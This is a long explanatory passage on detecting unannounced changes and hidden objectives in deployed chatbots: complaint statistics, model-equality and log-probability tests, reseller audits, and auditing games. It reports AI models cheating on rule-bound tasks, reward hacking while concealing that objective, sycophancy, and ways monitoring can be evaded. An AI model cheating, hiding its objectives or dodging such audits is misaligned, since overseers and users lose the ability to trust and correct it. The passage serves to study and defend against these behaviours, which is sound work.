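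The advertising industry also has reason to want proof that chatbots keep recommendations separate from paid content. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for the industry body NAI, Snyder argues that the medium's long-term value depends on a "clear and verifiable separation" between the two.

### Whether ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers

Several outside studies relate only indirectly to OpenAI's promise. SE Ranking, a search marketing company, ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found advertisements on about 26% of them. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that the answers mentioned the advertiser's brand only 4.44% of the time, and concludes that buying an advertisement does not seem to make a brand much more likely to appear in the answers.

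That conclusion needs a baseline that the article doesn't give. If ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands in 2% of answers without the advertisements, 4.44% would be more than double. Even if advertising had caused every mention, it would have added the brand to fewer than one answer in 20. But the figure doesn't cover answers that use faint praise to discourage people from buying a rival's product and never mention the advertiser.

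Floodlight, an advertising company, reached a similar result with 550 queries. Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* reports that 84% of the queries returned no advertisements, so only about 88 returned any.

A larger academic audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues used 91 simulated accounts and more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the 3,602 advertisements they collected were clearly separate from the answers. That finding concerns where the advertisements appear, which is easier to check than whether they affect the answers. The audit also found that the odds of receiving an advertisement fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, a pattern that no single user could have seen. The researchers could not say why, and differences in what the accounts talked about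 might explain it.

Another marketing firm, Seer Interactive, did report a change in the answers. *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* examined 206,412 responses covering 43 brands and dated a shift to 1 December 2025, which the firm interpreted as preparation for advertising. The records may well show a real change, but its timing is not evidence of its purpose, since a new model or a different method of searching the web could also have caused it. The baseline also covered only 17 days.

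OpenAI's settings would allow a more direct test. Free users can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages, so researchers could set up pairs of identical accounts, opt out of advertisements on one account in each pair, and ask both the same shopping questions. If advertisers' brands appeared in 4% of answers without advertisements and 5% with them, detecting the difference would take about 6,700 independent answers from each group. Researchers would also have to count the caveats attached to rival products. If OpenAI had trained the model itself to favour advertisers, both accounts would receive the same biased answers, so researchers would need answers saved before those companies began to advertise.

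## Turning many users' complaints into a test

Most people who suspect that a chatbot has changed complain about it rather than set up paired accounts or keep logs. Walker (2026) described one poll in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*. Over 60% of more than 1,200 voters thought Google's Gemini had become worse in recent months. The poll followed a run of Reddit threads calling Gemini "dumber", readers chose whether to vote, and 5.6% of the voters did not use Gemini, so the result could reflect a worse model or a popular grievance. Even with internal data, Anthropic at first found it hard to tell complaints about Claude Code from ordinary variation.

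Shipt shoppers sent in their pay histories, including orders that had paid well, whereas people who complain usually report only their bad experiences. These complaints can still become statistical evidence if someone collects them in one place and knows how many people could have reported. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a test for doing this. A related proposal, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), describes the organisation that would have to run it.

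### From reports to an alarm

An administrator first decides which system the database covers and who may report. Reporters could include users, their relatives, or patients whose doctors use an AI note-taker. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A company knows when it released each update and can fix the problems it finds, but Dai, Raji and colleagues warn that it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outside body can apply public pressure but knows little beyond what the reports contain.

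The administrator then divides users into groups and works out what share of the reports to expect from each. If a fifth of users have a new version of a chatbot, and they have no more trouble than anyone else, they should send about a fifth of the reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues mostly used demographic groups, but they point out that a group could also be everyone who received one batch of a medicine. The natural equivalents for a chatbot are model versions and periods of time. A week with 2% of the year's use, for example, should produce about 2% of the year's reports.

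Small excesses may not matter, so the administrator chooses a factor, β, and the test is whether a group's share of the reports exceeds β times its expected share. If users of the new version are expected to send 20% of the reports, a β of 1.5 sets the threshold at 30%.

The test runs after every report and can work like the gambler described earlier, who starts with one dollar. She now bets that the next report will come from the new version, at odds that would be fair if 30% of reports did. Suppose each report from the new version multiplies her money by 1.35 and every other report multiplies it by 0.85. At a 30% share she gains nothing on average, because 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1. If the share is 50%, her money typically grows by about 7% per report and reaches $20 after about 44 reports. The administrator raises the alarm at $20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.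 The real test adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

To test ten versions at once, the administrator would raise the threshold from $20 to $200. But the gambler's money compounds, so reaching $200 would take about 77 reports, less than twice as many as reaching $20.

An alarm shows only that a group sends too many reports. To draw a conclusion about harm, the administrator needs an assumption about how readily people report it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues divide the number of reports by the number of harmful incidents, and call the result the report-to-incidence ratio. If a group's ratio is at most b times the average, then

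harm rate in the group ÷ average harm rate ≥ β ÷ b

In their example, a group sends at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports and over-reports by at most 25%. Its members therefore suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average person. If they might be twice as likely as average to report a harm, this lower bound falls to 0.875, which is no evidence of extra harm. The administrator can't determine b from the reports, so they must estimate it from other data or assume a value.

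### Vaccine side effects and mortgage refusals

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, an American government database of suspected vaccine side effects, and replayed them in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's expected share from vaccination figures. They limited the chance of a false alarm to 10%, so with 29 groups the gambler in the betting test needed $290.

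They also tried a simpler test that counts a group's reports and raises the alarm when the count exceeds β times the expected number by a safety margin. One version of the margin guarantees the false-alarm limit at any sample size, while a narrower one guarantees it only approximately. With β at 2, the tests would have raised these alarms in 2021:

| Test | Total reports before the alarm for men aged 18–29 | Total reports before the alarm for boys aged 12–17 |
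|---|---|---|
| Count, approximate margin | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Count, guaranteed margin | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |

Raising β to 3 would have delayed the betting test's alarm for young men only until 5 April, after 80 reports. The studies that confirmed young men's higher risk came later and used much more data. But the researchers knew in advance to examine myocarditis, which doctors' case reports had pointed to in early 2021. Monitoring hundreds of symptoms in a database would have required a higher threshold for each.

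For mortgages the researchers had no complaints, so they simulated them. They used about 183,000 real applications that three large American lenders had refused in 2019, and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm they wanted to find was the refusal of people whose debts were low relative to their income. The table shows the average number of reports the betting test needed to flag its first group:

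| Who reported | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone the lenders refused | 519 | 9,977 |
| Mostly applicants in financial difficulty | 403 | 4,629 |

The test raised an alarm soonest when the people with the weakest grounds for complaint reported most. In that case, with β at 1.6, the approximate counting test first flagged groups whose rate of harm was on average only 5% above normal. It correctly identified groups that sent too many reports, but those reports were a poor guide to harm. Some groups in this simulation had a report-to-incidence ratio 2.7 times the average, so being flagged at a β of 1.6 did not guarantee that a group had any extra harm.

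### How publicity can imitate a fault

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users a month. Of those affected by a fault, 1% send a report, and so do 0.5% of everyone else, for other reasons. If the fault affects a share s of users, the expected number of reports is

100,000 × [0.01 × s + 0.005 × (1 − s)] = 500 × (1 + s)

Now suppose press coverage doubles everyone's willingness to report:

| Share of users affected | Reports in a normal month | Reports after press coverage |
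|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 550 | 1,100 |
| 25% | 625 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 750 | 1,500 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A rise from 500 reports to 1,000 could therefore mean that the fault has reached every user, or that only the news coverage has changed. Smaller faults are hard to detect even without publicity. By the sample-size formula for rates, an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 500 to 550 reports would require about 328,000 users in each period instead of 100,000.

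Comparing two versions during the same month removes much of the effect of publicity. Suppose the company gives a new version to a random half of users, and half of the people using it experience the fault. They and the new version's other users send 375 reports, while users of the old version send 250. The new version therefore accounts for 60% of reports instead of the expected 50%. If press coverage doubles both numbers, the share is still 60%.

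This remedy fails if the coverage names the new version and only its users report more. Even with no fault, they would then send 500 reports and the others 250. Their 67% share would be higher than the share the real fault produced. Outsiders may also be unable to make the comparison, because users often don't know which version they have or because hardly anyone is still on the old one, as happened after OpenAI's flattering update.

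### Why people's willingness to report changes

If one popular post prompts 50 people to report a problem, their reports provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones. An administrator can ask when each incident happened and count only those that people had recorded before the post appeared, or investigate a random sample of reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues also note that problems that make good posts get more attention on social media. GPT-4o's flattery produced funny and alarming screenshots, and OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. Reddit threads from about the same time described delusions that had developed over weeks of conversation, but these prompted no comparable response.

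*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured each topic's share of posts on a Reddit forum to reduce the effect of sudden surges. In the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5, the forum had about 700 posts a day, compared with a three-year average of 125, so raw counts of many topics would have jumped. A sequential test applied to 137,154 posts could have raised an alarm about users' growing emotional engagement with ChatGPT by October 2024, six months before the flattering update. Posts about therapy and companionship had started to increase soon after GPT-4o's release that May, though the researchers do not claim to have proved that the model caused the increase.

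A topic's share of complaints can differ greatly from its share of use. At least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 in its first week involved emotional engagement, but OpenAI's figures put companionship and social or emotional issues at about 2% of ChatGPT messages. The gap may mean the change mattered most to a small group that a count of messages would have missed.

The share of complaints can also rise because posts on other topics become less common. Among the forum's requests for help, posts asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while posts about it not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. If 100 of 1,000 posts are complaints and 500 beginners' questions disappear, complaints rise from 10% to 20% of posts even though their number stays the same.

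Users may report less as a product's novelty fades, which can also hide a fault. Suppose that some months after a launch, reporting falls by a fifth, to 0.8% of affected users and 0.4% of everyone else. If a fault affected a quarter of users, users would then send 500 reports in total, as many as they did at launch without the fault. An administrator could compare each month with the same month after earlier launches, or restart the test after each release, as Dai, Garcia and colleagues allow.

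Growth in users has the opposite effect, raising the count even if the product stays the same. Dividing reports by the number of users corrects for this, but that number is often unavailable. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, counts posts on X in which users describe AI systems acting against their wishes. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July, almost double June's total. The observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). News that summer of OpenAI's models breaking into another company's systems may have made people more willing to post.

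Organised groups can send false reports, much as they flood films and games with bad reviews. Because so few honest users report, 500 false reports in the example would look like a fault affecting all 100,000 users. A company's supporters could also hide a fault in a new version by filing reports about the old one. Allowing one report per verified account and checking a random sample of reports against the company's logs would make both tactics harder, but checking the logs needs the company's cooperation.

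No reporting system can detect harm that people do not notice. If affected users report at the same 0.5% rate as everyone else, the expected count stays at 500 however far the fault spreads. The book experiment came close to this, since hidden persuasion barely increased reports of bias. Sometimes someone other than the affected person can report the harm. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback from healthcare workers whose AI software writes up appointments. The workers caught transcription errors that patients might never have seen, most significantly errors about medication and treatment. The researchers could not estimate the overall risk from the feedback.

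Checking reports also conflicts with privacy. A transcript can confirm that an incident happened but may reveal the user's health, finances or relationships. The sequential test needs only the group each report belongs to, such as the version and date, so an administrator could collect those two facts from everyone and request transcripts only from a random sample.

### Public reporting channels in 2026

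Public channels for reporting AI behaviour mainly collect individual incidents. FLARE-AI, which opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, accepts reports from anyone about any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, explain that its form has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and that FLARE-AI so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), surveyed 12 existing systems and found that researchers often don't know where to report a flaw and that recipients rarely share reports.

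In the EU, anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the AI Act can use an official complaints tool. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, people can attach documents and write in any official EU language, but they cannot complain anonymously.

The AI Incident Database also has a public submission form, but its entries are mostly news events. One recent entry concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, which is evidence about the officer rather than about a change in the system. The OECD's monitor lists about 14,700 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles. The OECD reports that incidents have received more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator of that share is the number of news events, not the number of users.

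None of these channels pairs its reports with the number of people using each system, so their reports can't give a rate per user. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public mechanism in mainstream use for AI that combines individual reports, statistical evaluation and a commitment to act on the results. They contrast VAERS, where officials look for patterns, with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database, which passes each complaint to the company concerned for a response. They know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from the patterns academics have found in those complaints.

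The vaccine experiment was possible because a separate government dataset recorded how many people of each age and sex had been vaccinated. AI companies could similarly publish how many people use each model version each week, which would not identify anyone. But no company has that number for a model that people download and run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such open models, and AI agents, urgently need independent incident reporting.

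## Statistical tests for unannounced model changes

User reports depend on what people notice and whether they complain. Researchers can avoid both problems by repeatedly sending an endpoint the same prompts and comparing the answers. The cheapest versions of this method cost a few dollars a year or less and can detect changes that no user would notice, but they reveal very little about why a model changed or what its objectives are now.

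### The prime-number test of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on the same questions and seemed to show a large decline. On one task, saying whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

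All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-4 had changed its usual guess, and testing only primes had made this look like a collapse in ability.

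Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. The middle row here follows from the other two:

| Numbers tested | Correct in March | Correct in June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Most of the March score of 84% could have come from checking only the last digit. The researchers drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those composites end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would also have scored about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, which may be why the March version did so much worse on their numbers. However, Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers closely and found the reasoning mostly sound.

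On either reading, GPT-4's response to the instruction to think step by step changed. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and four in June, enough for little more than "No". The instruction had helped the March version, which scored only 59.6% without it. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but described it as a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt), not in capability (what it can do with a suitable one). They made a similar objection to the study's programming test, which counted any answer that would not run exactly as written as a failure. The June version had begun to add explanatory text around its code.

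A test of ability needs questions with different correct answers, more than one wording of each question, and a score that separates content from format. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, users whose software depended on the old format still had a problem, because a change in a model's behavior can break a program as thoroughly as a loss of ability.

OpenAI had also labelled the March and June models as different versions, so users could tell without a statistical test that something had changed. Later researchers studied endpoints that are supposed to stay the same.

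### Comparing samples of text

These later tests don't need correct answers. They are two-sample tests that compare a model's old outputs with its new ones.

In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues measured simple features of each text, such as its length and how positive it sounded, and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the point where two samples differ most. For example, if 30% of the old texts and 45% of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, and the gap is no larger at any other length, the test statistic is 0.15.

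The method requires only text, but a lot of it. Dima and colleagues mixed the outputs of two OpenAI models in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count distinguished 97% of the pairs whose proportions differed by three percentage points, and none of those that differed by two. They also compared each of five models with itself, using a measure of how predictable each text was, and got no false alarms.

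In another experiment they added a line to the system prompt of Meta's Llama 3 and had it write 3,000 book reviews. The line told the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The average sentiment of the reviews, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Sentiment also fell, to 0.48, when the line instead mentioned "the brightest and happiest LLM ever". The test detected both hidden lines, but anyone who tried to infer the wording of the second from its effect would have guessed the opposite of what it said.

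Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, needed far fewer texts because they compared the wording itself. Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). It averages these counts over pairs within the old sample, pairs within the new sample, and pairs with one answer from each. It then adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. If nothing has changed, answers should match as often between samples as within them, and the result should be close to zero.

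Suppose the old answers to a prompt are "red then blue" and "red then green", and the new ones are "red or blue" and "red or pink". The two old answers match in two positions, and so do the two new ones. Comparing each old answer with each new one gives 2, 1, 1 and 1 matches, an average of 1.25. The test statistic is

2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5

To judge whether 1.5 is large, the observer can run a permutation test, shuffling the answers between the groups and recalculating the statistic. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, which here give 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The real grouping gives the highest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to show a change. With hundreds of answers there are many more ways to shuffle them, and a result higher than 95% of the shuffled results is significant at the 5% level.

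Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and compared about ten answers per prompt from each of the two sources. They tried to detect watermarked models (which hide a statistical pattern in their text) and quantised models (whose weights are stored less precisely to save money). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves as a baseline. They flagged 11 endpoints as different from the originals, and each audit cost less than $1. With the false-alarm rate set at 1% per endpoint, chance alone would produce about 0.3 false alarms across the 31. It is less clear why the flagged endpoints differed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every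 test, and the researchers thought one of them gave less varied answers than the original. A different setting for randomness could cause that without any change to the weights.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much weaker, with power against quantised versions of smaller models always below 20% and usually about 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 5% power does no better than chance. The paper also reports that two copies of one model can look different if they run on different serving software, so some alarms may not reflect a change in the model.

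### Tracking the probability of one token

A model's output text shows which words it chose but not how close it came to choosing others. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates for each token. A change to the model can shift these numbers even when it is too small to change which token the model chooses.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the single letter "x" as the prompt and requests a one-token reply. The test averages each candidate token's log probability over the old requests and over the new ones, takes the difference between the two averages, and then averages these differences across candidates. Suppose one candidate's average goes from −1.20 to −1.50 (a drop in probability from about 30% to 22%) and another's goes from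 −2.00 to −2.10. The test statistic is (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20. A permutation test is again necessary because log probabilities vary with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing, even when the model stays the same.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them a little more, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They scored each test by how often a real change produced a larger statistic than no change did, so guessing would score 0.5. Model equality testing scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, log-probability tracking costs $0.14 a year with one request an hour, while model equality testing costs $146 a year because it sends 25 prompts every hour.

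The main drawback is limited access to log probabilities. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, only 23% returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when used through OpenRouter.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. A test at the 5% level, repeated hourly, would raise about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year. One solution is a sequential test, but they chose a simpler and very strict rule. They compared each run of 24 requests with the next and reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

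They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of suspected changes was also higher. It works out to about 0.3 per endpoint per year for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, and about 1.1 for the other seven providers. People who choose an open model partly for its stability may therefore not get that stability when a company runs the model for them.

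No ground truth exists to confirm any of the 37. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without this information, nobody can calculate how many of the alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed.

### Prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

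*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves similar sensitivity on endpoints that return only text. It relies on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the highest-scoring token and so give the same reply to the same prompt. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding and server load can determine which ranks first, and repeated requests produce both. A tiny change to the model is then enough to put one token clearly ahead, so that every request returns it.

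To find these prompts, the researchers sent each endpoint up to a few thousand very short prompts, three times each, and kept the ones whose replies differed. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

Suppose a prompt gets the reply "A" half the time and "B" the other half. An observer collects ten replies now and ten more next month, and raises the alarm if either letter appears in one set but not the other. The error rates follow directly:

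- If the model has not changed, the chance that ten replies are all the same is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. This could happen in either set, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.4%.
- If the model now always replies "A", the observer misses the change only if all ten of the earlier replies were also "A". The chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

For regular monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used 50 earlier replies per prompt but only three new ones. In the idealised case above, three replies from an unchanged model all agree a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would be nearly useless. The team therefore averaged the differences across five prompts. The chance that an unchanged model gives unanimous replies to all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

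Each check takes 15 one-token requests, so hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method scored 0.9 on a larger set of altered models, while the best competing method that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67.

In a field trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may have been similar swaps of a DeepSeek model. The confirmed case is some evidence that the method works, but that change was very large, and the trial does not show how well the method detects subtle changes on commercial endpoints.

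### Testing resellers

Many developers buy access to models through resellers, also called relays, which pass each request to another company's endpoint. A dishonest reseller could charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheap one. The customer can't see the substitution, but the company that made the model usually offers an official endpoint, which provides a good baseline for comparison.

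Language models are bad at choosing at random, and when asked to pick a number or a colour, different models favour different answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this to compare a suspect endpoint with the official one. They put five such questions to the official endpoint 1,000 times each and to the suspect endpoint 50 times each. If the official model picks red 60% of the time, 50 answers from an honest reseller should include about 30 reds, and 15 would be strong evidence of a difference.

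A chi-squared test measures the gap between the observed and expected counts for each of the five questions. The researchers then combine the results using a formula that gives the most weight to the strongest evidence, because two models may have the same most common answers to four questions and differ only on the fifth.

The researchers tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. At a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four claimed models they examined in detail. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for these models, plus a one-time cost of at most $0.96 to collect the official answers. The researchers knew which model each endpoint ran, so the results don't show how many resellers cheat.

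Unlike the other tests, this one can sometimes identify the cause. In simulations with 30 answers per question, it almost always picked the correct substitute from the 15 candidates. It could also estimate the share of requests sent to the substitute. When the true share was half, the typical error with 50 answers per question was about six percentage points. But the method assumes that the cause is a substitution and that the substitute is among the candidates.

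A reseller can fail the test while serving the right model. When Miao and colleagues added instructions such as "answer in lowercase", the test flagged DeepSeek's genuine model at least 99% of the time. A dishonest reseller can also pass by recognising the five questions and sending only those to the real model. Auditors could make this harder by changing the questions often, though they would need new official answers each time.

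The tests differ mainly in what they require from the endpoint and how much they cost:

| Test | Output needed | Size of one check | Reported cost | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | Text | 11,000 texts per sample | None given | Detected 97% of three-point differences in a mixture |
| Model equality testing | Text | About 250 answers | Under $1 per audit | 77.4% median power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
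| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 24 requests before and 24 after, in the field | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Score of 0.915 |
| Nearly tied prompts | Text at zero temperature | 15 requests | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Score of 0.9 |
| Reseller test | Text | 250 requests | $0.003–$0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct decisions |

The scores of 0.915 and 0.9 summarise performance over all possible alarm thresholds, not power at a single threshold, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would not necessarily catch 90% of changes.

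### Why an alarm says nothing about the objective

A sensitive test responds to anything that alters the output, including new weights, a new system prompt, different graphics processors and an update to the serving software. Chauvin and colleagues state that log-probability tracking cannot distinguish between these causes. On one endpoint they flagged, only the text attached to the probabilities had changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts between tokens and text. A more sensitive test raises more alarms of this kind. The replacement of one Mistral model with another was a much bigger change, but an observer still could not tell from it whether the provider wanted to save money, retire an old product or improve its service.

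Tests can also miss a change of objective that affects only certain topics, depending on how the company makes the change. Further training tends to alter a model's answers on unrelated topics too. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code and could then detect the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. If a company trained a model to favour one political party, the reply to "x" might therefore shift slightly, and the observer would learn that the model had changed but not that the change involved politics.

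If the company instead uses a classifier to pick out certain requests and treats only those differently, as Anthropic did with its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, the reply to "x" does not change. Repeating the test more times would not help, because its prompts never trigger the restriction.

### Measuring conduct instead

Other testers give a model tasks in which it could misbehave and count how often it does. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had five models from OpenAI and Anthropic search for hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems without breaking the rules of each task. All five tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

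Such a rate is much closer to what people want to know than a shift in a token's probability. A rise in cheating shows that a model has become more willing to break rules for a better result, at least in those scenarios. It does not identify the objective, since a model might cheat to earn a high score or finish sooner, or because it misunderstood the rules.

Conduct also takes far more work to measure. Each run can be a long task with many steps, and rare behaviour requires many runs. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, the chance of seeing no cheating in n independent runs is 0.992ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 5%:

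n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.992) ≈ 373 runs

Detecting a change in how often a behaviour occurs takes more than seeing it once. An 80% chance of noticing that cheating had doubled from 0.8% to 1.6% of runs would require about 2,900 runs before the change and another 2,900 after it, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates.

The choice of scenarios matters as much as the number of runs. If a model cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in 24 others, and all 25 were equally common, its overall rate of cheating would be 0.8%. An observer who ran that one scenario 15 times would have a 96% chance of catching it, but one who tested only the other 24 would never see it cheat.

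The measured rate of cheating also depends on how well the reviewer recognises it. UK AISI used a language model to review its test records and warned that it might miss some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. A better or worse reviewer could shift the rate without any change in the model. Even when cheating is fairly common, small differences in its rate are hard to confirm. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take about 2,400 runs of each model, so an observer who saw one model's rate move from 14.1% to 11.4% over a few hundred runs could not tell whether its conduct had improved.

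Chauvin and colleagues suggest using a cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one. Hourly checks would cost a few dollars a year, and an alarm would prompt a new round of conduct tests. But the provider may have withdrawn the old model by the time the alarm goes off, so the observer would need to have completed the first 2,900 runs while that model was still available.

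## Experiments with deliberately hidden objectives

Statistical alarms don't reveal what objective a model is pursuing, and nobody outside the company that runs a commercial chatbot can check a guess about it. Researchers have therefore trained models to have hidden objectives, then had other people or AI agents look for those objectives.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a secret flaw and another team investigates without knowing what the flaw is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores rather than what the scores were supposed to encourage, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

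Four teams are too few to estimate how often auditors succeed. Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team also can't play the same game twice, because it would already know the answer.

Researchers can rerun an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent played the same game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. It found the objective in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had used the same game while developing it.

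The training-data search and the interpretability tools, which ordinary users don't have, were key to winning. In one successful run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A user who noticed the same pattern might reasonably have suspected an advertising deal.

### Chatting compared with looking inside

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of games from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of training the behaviour in, and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. Some behaviours are close to objectives, such as steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached. Others are habits, such as becoming more peppy as a conversation goes on.

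An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
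| Tools that read or alter the model's internals (average of five) | About 36% |

Chat alone was enough to detect behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. But the agent found deference to users who were wrong, a form of sycophancy, in only 17 of 64 runs using chat alone.

The three best methods do not need access to the model's internals, but they need more control over the input than a chat app normally gives. They take the model out of its usual assistant role, which can expose things it has learned to withhold in that role. The agent did better with these methods than with chat alone only when the helper model wrote a varied set of prompts.

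The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations.

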